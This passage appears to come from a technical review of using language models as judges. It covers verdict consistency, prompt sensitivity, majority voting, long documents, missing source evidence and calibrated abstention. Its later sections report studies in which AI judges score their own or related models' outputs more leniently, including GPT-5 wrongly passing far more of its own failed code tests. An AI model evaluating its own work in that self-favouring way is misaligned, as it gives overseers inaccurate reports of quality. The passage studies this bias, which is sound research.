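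Across the 13 judges, the more consistent ones also made fewer errors on two benchmarks with known answers, with correlations of about 0.80 and 0.89. SAGE could therefore help a team without labels discard weak judges, but it can't detect consistent mistakes. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would score perfectly on both consistency measures.

### Wording, criteria and rating scales

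Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested whether rewording the prompt changed the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared pairs of answers to ten questions, judging each pair 20 times with each of two prompts meant to be equivalent. The most common verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the verdicts on several questions were unstable even with one prompt. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than phrasing.

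Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made much smaller changes. They added typing errors, added line breaks or replaced a few words with synonyms, then had seven judges score the same texts with each version. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the properties of the test. Here it separates the quality of a text from the properties of the judging prompt. The chance that a text scores at least k is

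P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

where θ is the text's quality as this judge perceives it. The threshold β_k is the quality at which a score of at least k has a probability of one half, and α sets how sharply the probability rises around that point. Each version of the prompt has its own α and thresholds, but a text keeps the same θ.

The researchers then estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences in perceived quality rather than measurement error. They treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the seven judges for three sets of texts.

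| Texts | Criterion | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Relevance | 0.83–0.93 |
| News summaries | Factual consistency | 0.55–0.91 |
| Assistant answers | Complexity | 0.77–0.89 |
| Assistant answers | Helpfulness | 0.64–0.86 |
| Assistant answers | Correctness | 0.54–0.76 |
| Assistant answers | Coherence | 0.40–0.68 |
| Dialogue replies | Understandability | 0.34–0.53 |

A judge's reliability on one criterion is a poor guide to its reliability on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reliability was 0.91 for relevance and 0.55 for factual consistency on the same summaries. All seven judges were less reliable on correctness than on complexity.

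Reliability also falls when most texts get the same score, because the scores then contain little information about which text is better. This may explain some of the low values for factual consistency, since the experts' SummEval scores also varied little on that criterion. The low values therefore don't mean that factual scoring is inherently less reliable, a conclusion that would contradict Haldar and Hockenmaier's results. Understandability had only two possible scores. When the researchers changed the scale for naturalness, another dialogue criterion, from three points to five, the judges' reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95.

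They also measured how much the relationship between scores and perceived quality varied across prompt versions, and accepted variation of up to 10 percent. On factual consistency, the variation was 5 percent for GPT-4o and 92 percent for GPT-4o-mini. No judge met both standards on every criterion. More detailed instructions usually made the judges less sensitive to small edits, although asking them to reason step by step made some more sensitive.

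### How many repeats a majority vote needs

The usual remedy for random variation is to run the judge several times and take the most common verdict. Yagubyan estimated how many runs this takes. The main experiment had 29 tasks, each with two good answers of similar quality, and both judges compared each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6 percent of runs differed from the most common verdict. On one task, 56 percent did, so the most common of the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) appeared in only 44 percent of runs.

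A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6 percent of the time. A vote over 3 runs matched it about 90 percent of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95 percent. According to the abstract, high-variance questions need 15 runs to reach 95 percent, but in the detailed results 15 runs reached only 90 percent on those questions. Even 50 runs didn't reach 95 percent on them, so another set of 50 runs could well produce a different majority.

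These numbers are rough guides, since they come from two small OpenAI models judging deliberately close answers. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers between runs, so position bias caused some of the changes. At a temperature of 0, the share of verdicts that differed from the majority fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

The 50-run majority is only the answer the judge gives most often. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared majority votes with human labels on the summary task, using balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight. Voting over three runs raised balanced accuracy from 59.1 to 61.4 percent for Llama, from 69.8 to 72.3 for DeepSeek and from 79.4 to 80.6 for Qwen3. Turning off sampling lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run. The researchers conclude that removing the variation hurts performance, but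 these drops are no larger than the normal variation between runs.

### What repeats can and can't fix

Repeats can correct a judge that is usually right about an item but occasionally slips. If it is usually wrong, they make the error more certain. Suppose the heat pump report has 40 cited claims of three kinds:

- On 28 clear claims, the judge is always right.
- On 8 borderline claims, it is right in 80 percent of runs.
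- On 4 claims that overstate their sources in confident prose, it is right in only 10 percent of runs.

If the runs vary independently, the expected numbers of correct verdicts are:

| Claims | 1 run | Vote over 3 runs | Vote over 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (28) | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Borderline (8) | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Overstated (4) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total (40) | 34.8 | 35.3 | 35.9 |

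For a borderline claim, a vote over three runs is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90. For an overstated claim, the probability is only 0.03. No number of repeats can raise the expected total above 36. Sending claims with split votes to a person would still miss most overstated claims, because all three runs would accept an overstated claim 73 percent of the time.

The same limit applies to ratings. If a judge has a stable error of b and a random error with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average over K runs is

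b² + σ²/K

In Yagubyan's data, the standard deviation across repeated runs (σ) was about 0.6 on a ten-point scale. If the judge is also half a point too lenient, its typical error is 0.78 points with one run and 0.53 with the average of ten, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.5.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how often repeated runs share their errors on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs, many of which include a bad answer designed to look appealing. An error correlation of 0 means the runs err independently, and 1 means all runs on an item are right or all are wrong. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, even with a temperature of 0.7 to encourage variation. Voting therefore hardly helped. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3 percent of pairs with one vote, 47.5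 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five.

### Repeatability beside human ratings

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured both how consistently two models scored answers and how closely their scores matched human ones. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times, and nine people scored the same answers. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen gave the same score all three times for 92.3 percent, but its scores were closer to the human ones, with a correlation of 0.340 and an average excess of 9.5 points. Llama's typical error was 28 points, while its scores for the same answer usually varied by less than one point, so averaging more runs would have barely reduced the error.

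We probably can't infer much about strong judges from the size of this gap. Both judges were small, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The median answer was only 77 characters long. The human raters also agreed unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, more than twice that in Mukherjee and colleagues' study. But one clear example is enough to show that high repeatability doesn't guarantee agreement with people.

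Newer judges show a similar separation. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* had five of them compare 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The researchers ran this procedure three times on 500 pairs.

| Judge | Same result in all three repeats | Same verdict in both orders | Kappa with user votes |
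|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 85.8% | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.2% | 83.0% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.8% | 89.4% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.5% | 87.6% | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80.7% | 78.5% | 0.05 |

Opus was the most consistent when the order changed, but Gemini and Haiku were more repeatable. Norman and colleagues found a more extreme version of this mismatch in judges that were highly repeatable but had strong position bias.

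The more repeatable judges tended to agree more with users, but five judges are too few to establish a pattern. The kappas also understate the judges' quality. Each pair had only one user's vote, and because the researchers had removed pairs that users called a tie, every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. A majority vote over Gemini's three repeats would not have changed its agreement with users, because the repeats never differed.

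## Tests with long documents and missing evidence

A judge can repeat the same wrong verdict because its prompt lacks the text that would reveal the error, or because it overlooks that text among thousands of other words. Teams often choose a single judge because it can read long inputs, but this solves only part of the problem. In the heat pump evaluation, the judge must rate a long output, the twelve-page report, as a whole. The report also cites a long source, a 60-page government study, and the judge may need only one paragraph of it to check a claim. If the report states without a citation that most installers offer a ten-year warranty, the judge has no source to check the claim against, so being able to read more text doesn't help.

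### Long outputs

Most tests of LLM judges use short answers, which average 194 tokens on MT-Bench and 446 on JudgeBench. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on much longer texts. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six datasets with human judgments, and its outputs average 9,250 tokens. Seven models acted as judges, one of them both with and without reasoning. The table gives their average accuracy with no help, with a rubric, and with a reference, such as a known answer or an expert's report.

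| Dataset | What the judge assesses | Average tokens | No help | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Quality of research reports in Chinese | 18,013 | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| RealDeepResearch | Structure, presentation and bias of research reports | 10,131 | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| SurGE | Structure of scientific surveys | 28,758 | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| SurGE | Content of the same surveys | 28,758 | 58% | 49% | 54% |
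| WritingPreferenceBench | Creative writing | 3,509 | 58% | 58% | – |
| VerifyBench | Whether a final answer is correct | 3,053 | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| MA | Insight in medical reviews | 4,764 | 52% | 48% | 50% |

On VerifyBench, accuracy is the share of answers that the judge labels correctly. On the other datasets, it is the share of pairs that the judge ranks the same way people do. A tie counts as correct only if people also rated the two outputs equally, so a judge that gives many equal scores can fall below 50 percent.

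References helped mainly on VerifyBench, where the judge only has to compare a final answer with the known one. That dataset accounts for about three quarters of the average improvement. On the other datasets, references raised accuracy only from 52 to 54 percent. Rubrics helped most with research reports but made judges worse at assessing survey content and medical insight. On average, judges did slightly worse with both a rubric and a reference than with the reference alone.

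The judges' 71 percent agreement with experts on DeepResearch Bench, reached with a rubric, may be close to the human level, since the experts agreed with each other 68 percent of the time. However, the judges were compared with the average of three experts' scores, which is easier to match than one expert's. On RealDeepResearch, the averaged human scores were fairly reliable, so human disagreement probably explains less of the judges' low accuracy.

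GPT-5.2's results varied widely between tasks. Without help, it was the best at deciding whether an answer was correct, at 71 percent, but the second worst at ranking surveys by content, at 33 percent. Position bias can also be much stronger on long texts. Swapping the answers had changed only 13 percent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on MT-Bench, but on creative writing it picked the same position in both orders for 79 percent of the pairs. Kimi K2.6 did so for 11 percent.

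### Whether length itself causes errors

Chen, Dong and colleagues studied length by sorting each dataset from shortest to longest, splitting it into four equal groups, and comparing how accurate four of the stronger judges were in each group without help. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench, it was highest in the second-shortest group. It didn't fall on creative writing, where some judges did better on longer texts, and it showed no clear pattern on medical reviews.

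Even where accuracy fell, the cause may have been something other than length, such as difficulty, since hard questions often get long answers. In SurGE, a simple baseline system wrote surveys of about 2,000 tokens, while the other surveys averaged between 23,000 and 47,000. Most of the shorter pairs therefore include the baseline, which is probably easy to rank last. The longest pairs compare two elaborate automated systems, which judges might find harder to rank even if length made no difference.

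A judge can also fail to notice that little of a long output addresses the question. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The 12,000-token answer covered the software in detail but had only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and the human score was 5.87. A heat pump report could get an undeservedly high score in the same way if it filled eleven pages with general information and barely mentioned houses built before 1940.

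### Long sources

In LongRewardBench, the judge reads a long context and chooses between two responses that depend on it. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares ordinary LLM judges with decision models on 243 of the benchmark's items. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. One decision model, Kev-4B, is small enough to run on a laptop but accepts at most 65,536 tokens, so the table covers only the 216 items within that limit.

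| Judge | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 | 216 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% | 70.8% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% | 62.5% |

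GPT-5.6's accuracy stayed near 81 percent as the documents got longer. Kev-4B was about as accurate as the others at 4,000 tokens but lost almost 20 points at 8,000. The results at 64,000 tokens mean little, because there were only 17 items of that length and Kev-4B could accept only nine of them. It got four right, and one more would have raised its score from 44 to 56 percent.

A judge's accuracy on short inputs didn't predict its accuracy in these tests. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7 percent and GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84.4 percent, but on LongRewardBench Claude scored about 9 points lower than GPT-5.6. The decision model d1-ultra scored 84.6 percent on JudgeBench but accepts only 32,000 tokens, so it scored zero on the longest items.

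*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate when they saw a shortened prompt. In claim checking, cutting a long prompt to fit may remove the only passage that supports the claim.

Finding the relevant passages first is safer, and Subramanian recommends it for smaller decision models. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) developed an agent that checks summaries of legal cases whose documents often exceed 100,000 tokens. Its results were competitive with those of methods that read all the documents, at once or in pieces, and it used at least 36 percent fewer tokens.

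### What a judge must see to find an error

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested the same judges with and without the source. In one example, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answer three times without the passages and found no error. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. The answer was cautious and well written, and nothing in it revealed the mistake.

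In a larger test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether 1,100 claims had support. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Without the source document, their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5. With the document, it was between 0.775 and 0.795, so even the weakest judge did far better than the strongest had without it.

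Missing evidence can also make a judge reject correct statements. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check individual sentences in news summaries and varied what else it could read:

| Text shown with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| A correct reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The news article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
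| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without the article, the judge found most errors only because it flagged nearly everything. The reference summary didn't help, and giving the judge both removed most of the benefit of having the article. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a true sentence may look unsupported to a judge that compares it with the reference summary.

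Reference answers worked much better for questions with a single correct answer. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 with no evidence to 0.852 with the source material and 0.919 with the reference answer. A reference answer therefore suits an exam question but not a heat pump report, because two accurate reports may include different facts.

Giving the judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. In a test on retrieved passages, the judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer without a source, 7.5 with the right source, and 20.9 with an unrelated source of similar length. Adding as many as ten irrelevant documents to the right source did much less harm, lowering the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

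The judge also found almost as many errors with only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the text, as with the full source (90.8 percent compared with 92.7 percent). False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. They fell to 2.88 when the judge had the full source with numbered sentences and had to cite one for each complaint.

A judge that has the source may still use it poorly. On summaries of long documents, providing the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The share of errors found in free-text reviews is also uncertain, because measuring it requires deciding whether each complaint refers to a known error. With a lenient matching method, providing the source raised this share from 65 to 91 percent, but with a strict method it lowered the share from 95 to 92 percent. The test on 1,100 claims avoids this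 problem because the judge labels each claim.

### Memory, search or no verdict

If a claim has no source, a judge can rely on what it learned in training, search for evidence, or decline to give a verdict. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) propose a way to choose among these options while limiting the error rate. They tested four small judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on short factual questions.

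The judge first answers "true" or "false" from memory. Its uncertainty is

U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the probability it gives to "true". U is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If U is low enough, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, it searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains and leaves the question for a person.

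Low uncertainty isn't proof of accuracy. One judge wrongly accepted that Chad's flag is plain green, and corrected itself only after a search showed that the answer was Libya's former flag. The system therefore uses questions with known answers to decide how much uncertainty to allow:

1. Collect a calibration set, a sample of questions and candidate answers that already have correct labels.
2. Have the judge assess each answer both from memory and with search results, and record both verdicts and their uncertainties.
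3. Choose two uncertainty limits, one for memory and one for search. Count the verdicts the system would accept, m, and the errors among them, w.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. This is the rate R at which the chance of seeing w or fewer errors in m verdicts is only 5 percent:

   P(w or fewer errors in m verdicts, if the true rate is R) = 0.05

5. Use these uncertainty limits only if R is no higher than the error rate the team can tolerate.

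Suppose a team can tolerate errors in 10 percent of accepted verdicts. If the system accepts 200 verdicts in the calibration set and 12 are wrong, the observed error rate is 6 percent and R is about 9.5 percent, so the limits pass. If it accepts 50 verdicts and 3 are wrong, the observed rate is again 6 percent, but R is about 15 percent because the smaller sample makes the estimate less certain, so the limits fail.

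For limits fixed in advance, R is guaranteed to be at least as high as the true error rate in 95 percent of possible calibration sets. This guarantee applies to accepted verdicts as a group and doesn't give the probability that any one of them is right. It assumes that the calibration questions and the later ones are independent samples from the same population, that the task, judge and candidate stay the same, and that the quality of search results stays similar. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches about three months later, many of the pages had changed, but error rates stayed below the targets.

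In their main experiments, they tried many pairs of limits on the calibration data and kept the one that accepted the most verdicts, which makes it more likely that a pair passes by luck. Average error rates on new questions still stayed within the targets, but the formal guarantee requires a stricter calculation that accounts for the search. With a tolerated error rate of 20 percent, the stricter calculation reduced the share of verdicts accepted from 74 to 30 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 82 to 5 percent on Natural Questions. That calculation is very cautious, so a better method could probably accept more. A separate language model also supplied the "correct" labels by comparing answers with references, so any mistakes it made carry over into the guarantee.

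Search made the judges more accurate in every combination of judge, candidate and dataset. For Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, again with 20 percent errors tolerated, the system accepted 5 percent of verdicts from memory alone and 74 percent when it could search. According to the paper, versions without search accepted at most 7 percent, but its results give 57 percent for one that used the search prompt without any search results, so much of the gain may have come from the different prompt. With only 5 percent errors tolerated, no combination accepted more than 21 percent of verdicts and many accepted none, though stronger judges might do much better.

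Having to recalibrate the judge for each candidate seriously limits comparisons between candidates. With a 20 percent error tolerance on HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B as judge gave acceptable verdicts on 85 percent of one candidate's answers but only 27 percent of another's. Comparing the two on accepted verdicts alone would mean judging them on different sets of questions.

### The text each stage needs

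In the heat pump evaluation, the judge can rate clarity from the report and the request, which says that the reader has no technical training. Undefined terms, tangled sentences and a confusing order are visible in the report. But "This model produces 40 decibels" is equally clear whether the source gives 40 or 55, so to check a citation the judge also needs the source and has to decide whether it supports the claim.

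To check each of the 40 cited claims, the judge therefore needs the claim, enough of the report to understand it, and the relevant part of the source. If each claim's source has 8,000 tokens, reading all 40 sources takes 320,000 tokens and costs $1.60 at the Claude Opus 4.6 price used earlier. Selecting 11 percent of the text would reduce this to about 18 cents. But the selected sentences might include a noise level and omit a later warning that the figure applies only under test conditions. The team could send the judge the full source whenever a claim contains a number or a strong statement such as "will not disturb the neighbors".

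The ten uncited claims need a search or a verdict of "not checked". Suppose the judge correctly finds that 34 of the cited claims are true and 6 are false, and can't check the ten uncited ones. The report's accuracy is then between 68 percent (34/50) and 88 percent (44/50). That range is more informative than a single figure based partly on guesses. If the team uses the calibration method, it should sample claims from many reports, because claims from the same report often share a writer, a topic and misunderstandings.

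To check whether a report follows instructions, the judge needs the report and the complete request, including any requirements that the user can't see. Kumar and colleagues hid requirements such as format and length from a judge, then had AI models revise their answers in response to its criticisms. The share of requirements met fell by 8 percentage points, whereas it rose by about 6 points when the models were told to revise without any criticisms.

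Usefulness is harder than clarity to rate from the report alone, because advice based on false prices isn't useful even if it sounds sensible. The team could show the judge the results of the claim stage before it rates usefulness. The rating would then reflect known factual errors, but any mistake in the claim stage would affect both scores.

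## Crossed experiments on self-preference

A judge that has all the text it needs may still score some candidates more leniently than others. The best-studied example is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias toward the outputs of related models, usually from the same developer. Both are judge–candidate interactions, so they don't cancel out when one judge scores every candidate.

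How often a judge prefers its own work can't show whether it is biased. Suppose Claude compares 100 pairs of heat pump reports, each including one it wrote, and prefers its own report 80 times. It may be biased, or its report may have been better in all 80 of those pairs.

Crossed experiments help separate these explanations. Several models answer the same questions, and each model then judges all the answers. Researchers can compare a model's verdict on its own answer with the other models' verdicts on that answer, which holds the answer's quality constant.

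### Measuring bias on a fixed answer

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, ran such an experiment on medical questions. Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank that other judges give an answer minus the rank that its own author gives it. For model j's answer to question q,

D_jq = (1/(J − 1)) × Σ_{k≠j} r_kqj − r_jqj

where J is the number of judges and r_kqj is the rank that judge k gives the answer. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means that a judge puts its own answer closer to first place than the others do.

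Suppose four models each write a heat pump report and then rank all four reports:

| | Report A | Report B | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge D | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average rank from other judges | 1.00 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| Rank from its author | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer Rank Bias | 0 | +0.33 | +1.33 | +1.00 |

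Judge A ranks its own report first of the four but shows no bias, because every other judge also ranks it first. Judge D ranks its own report only third, but this is still biased because it is one place higher than the other judges rank it.

### Eight models on medical questions

Ansari and colleagues used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each judge saw the eight answers to a question in random order, without the models' names. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and then ranked them. The study's 13,760 judgments include those from follow-up tests.

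On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favored their own answers, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. Correcting for the order of the answers didn't change the average.

The table adds two measures from the study. Answer Score Bias is the score a judge gives its own answer minus the average score the other judges give that answer. The own-answer win rate is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own. With seven competing answers, a judge with a win rate of w ranks its own answer 1 + 7(1 − w) on average.

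| Judge | Rank from itself | Rank from others | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
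| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The three measures can give opposite results. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them above 93.7 percent of competitors. It was probably a harsh judge in general, which would lower its Answer Score Bias because that measure includes a judge's overall severity. Qwen 3.5 122B scored its own answers generously but ranked them near the bottom because they were weak. Its low win rate alone would wrongly suggest no self-preference.

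Answer Rank Bias can understate self-preference when a model's answers already rank near the top, because they have little room to rise. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average rank of 2.0, so its bias couldn't exceed about one place, and it reached 0.97. Claude Opus 5 may therefore favor itself more strongly than its fourth place in the table suggests.

The measure also treats the other judges as the standard, and they could be wrong. If they underrate an answer, the model that wrote it would look biased for scoring it correctly. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers at publication, so the study doesn't show how often this happened.

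### Removing the rubric and revealing the names

One possible explanation is that the five criteria reward a style that some models share. Ansari and colleagues had the judges rank the answers to 100 of the questions again without the criteria, and the average bias was 1.26 places. The judges picked the same top answer with and without the criteria 87 percent of the time.

When the researchers then labeled each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, on 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding names therefore isn't enough to prevent self-preference.

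The eight models also played physicians in 200 simulated consultations and judged one another's conversations at four lengths. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half as large as for single answers, and showed no clear trend by length. Qwen 3.5 122B had the best conversations after two turns and the worst after eight. Its own-answer win rate fell from 73 to 30 percent, but its Answer Rank Bias stayed positive at every length.

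Family preference was almost as strong as self-preference. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues note that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate family preference. But if both averages cover the same judgments, judges ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher, and their sibling's about 1.2 places higher, than judges from other families did.

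### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues also tested self-preference on two benchmarks where a program can check the answers, because medical answers have no simple answer key. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they turned each test the code should pass into a yes-or-no criterion. Twelve models produced answers and judged all the answers, including their own, one criterion at a time.

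For judge J and candidate G, the overestimation rate is

O(J, G) = criteria that G fails but J marks as met / all criteria that G fails

To measure self-preference, the researchers divide the judge's rate on its own outputs by its average rate on outputs from unrelated models:

ratio = O(J, J) / average O(J, G)

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient toward both. Dividing removes the effect of general leniency, so a judge that overlooks half the failures from each still has a ratio of 1.

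On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, eleven had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were significantly above 1. Strong models fail few of IFEval's instructions, so there is little data. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, for instance, is based on 32 failures, 7 of which it missed.

### How GPT-5 was 97 percent accurate with a ratio of 20

GPT-5 had the most extreme ratio on LiveCodeBench, even though it was also the most accurate judge. Its own code failed 337 of 5,685 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of those failures, or 38 percent. For unrelated models, it wrongly passed an average of 1.88 percent of failures, which gives a ratio of about 20.

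These 128 mistakes barely affected GPT-5's accuracy because they make up 0.2 percent of its about 68,000 verdicts. An overall accuracy figure can therefore hide a large difference in how a judge treats its own work.

The ratio can also make the practical effect look larger than it was. The 128 mistakes raised GPT-5's measured pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. Gemma 3 12B had a ratio of 0.97, so it showed no self-preference, but it overlooked 60 percent of its own failures, which raised its measured pass rate by 21 points.

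Part of GPT-5's ratio may come from how hard its mistakes are to judge. A strong programmer's bugs tend to be subtle, and Pombal and colleagues confirmed that better models' failures were harder to judge. When they compared GPT-5 only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, its ratio was 6.2, and it fell to 5.5 when they included only tests that both models failed. The same restriction lowered the ratio against Qwen3 235B from 19 to 12. These figures have wide margins of error, but difficulty seems to explain only some of the effect.

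Another possible cause is a shared misunderstanding. GPT-5 has to work through the problem to judge whether code passes a test, and the mistake that produced the bug could also lead GPT-5 to miss it. This would produce a high ratio even if GPT-5 didn't prefer its own style. It would also fit the family result, since GPT-5 overlooked failures 12 times as often when they came from its relative gpt-oss-120b as when they came from unrelated models.

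### Shifts in HealthBench scores

HealthBench includes subjective criteria that no program can check, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large judges as the reference. They calculated how far each judge's score for a candidate differed from the reference score, then subtracted that judge's average difference across all candidates. The result measures how much the judge favors or penalizes that candidate relative to its average treatment of all candidates.

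On the 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none. The reference panel included a model from every family, so it may have shared some of the bias, in which case the true effects could be larger.

Adding the shifts from Gemma's bias to the reference scores would move Gemma 3 4B from tenth place to fifth and GPT-5 from first to fourth. Self-preference is only part of the reason, because Gemma also lowered GPT-5's score by 12.5 points. With GPT-5 as judge, the winner stays the same, because GPT-5 already leads by 8 points on the reference scores and the bonus it gives itself widens that lead.

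Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe bad content and in some kinds of conversation, such as those about emergency referrals. However, it didn't clearly differ between criteria about accuracy and those about communication quality. A team therefore can't assume that a judge will score its own output fairly just because the question is factual.

The judging format mattered more. On IFEval, nine judges showed much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than with rubrics or direct ratings. Pombal and colleagues suggest that seeing two outputs together helps a judge recognize its own. Asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them at once.

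### Separating family preference from quality

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied whether judges prefer answers from their own model family in pairwise comparisons. It used four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A different model from the judge's family wrote that family's answers, so no judge compared its own. Each of the four judges compared all six pairs of families on 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

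An obvious way to measure family preference is to ask how much more often a judge supports its own family than the other three. But a strong family wins more comparisons with any judge. In the notation of the four-part score, with q_f as the family's strength relative to the average and g_ff as the extra support from its own judge, this measure equals

(4/3) × (q_f + g_ff)

The factor of 4/3 appears because the comparison is with the other three families, not with the average of all four. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the candidate family fixed and compare its own judge with the other three judges. The strength term then disappears, leaving

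(4/3) × g_ff

The table shows how much this changes the results. Support is the share of comparisons a family wins, counting a tie as half a win.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from other judges | Corrected preference (points) | Uncorrected measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
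| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |

The uncorrected measure makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair, although their corrected preferences are equal. It correlates at 0.95 with the model families' strength, so it mostly measures how good their answers are. The corrected preferences average 6.7 points.

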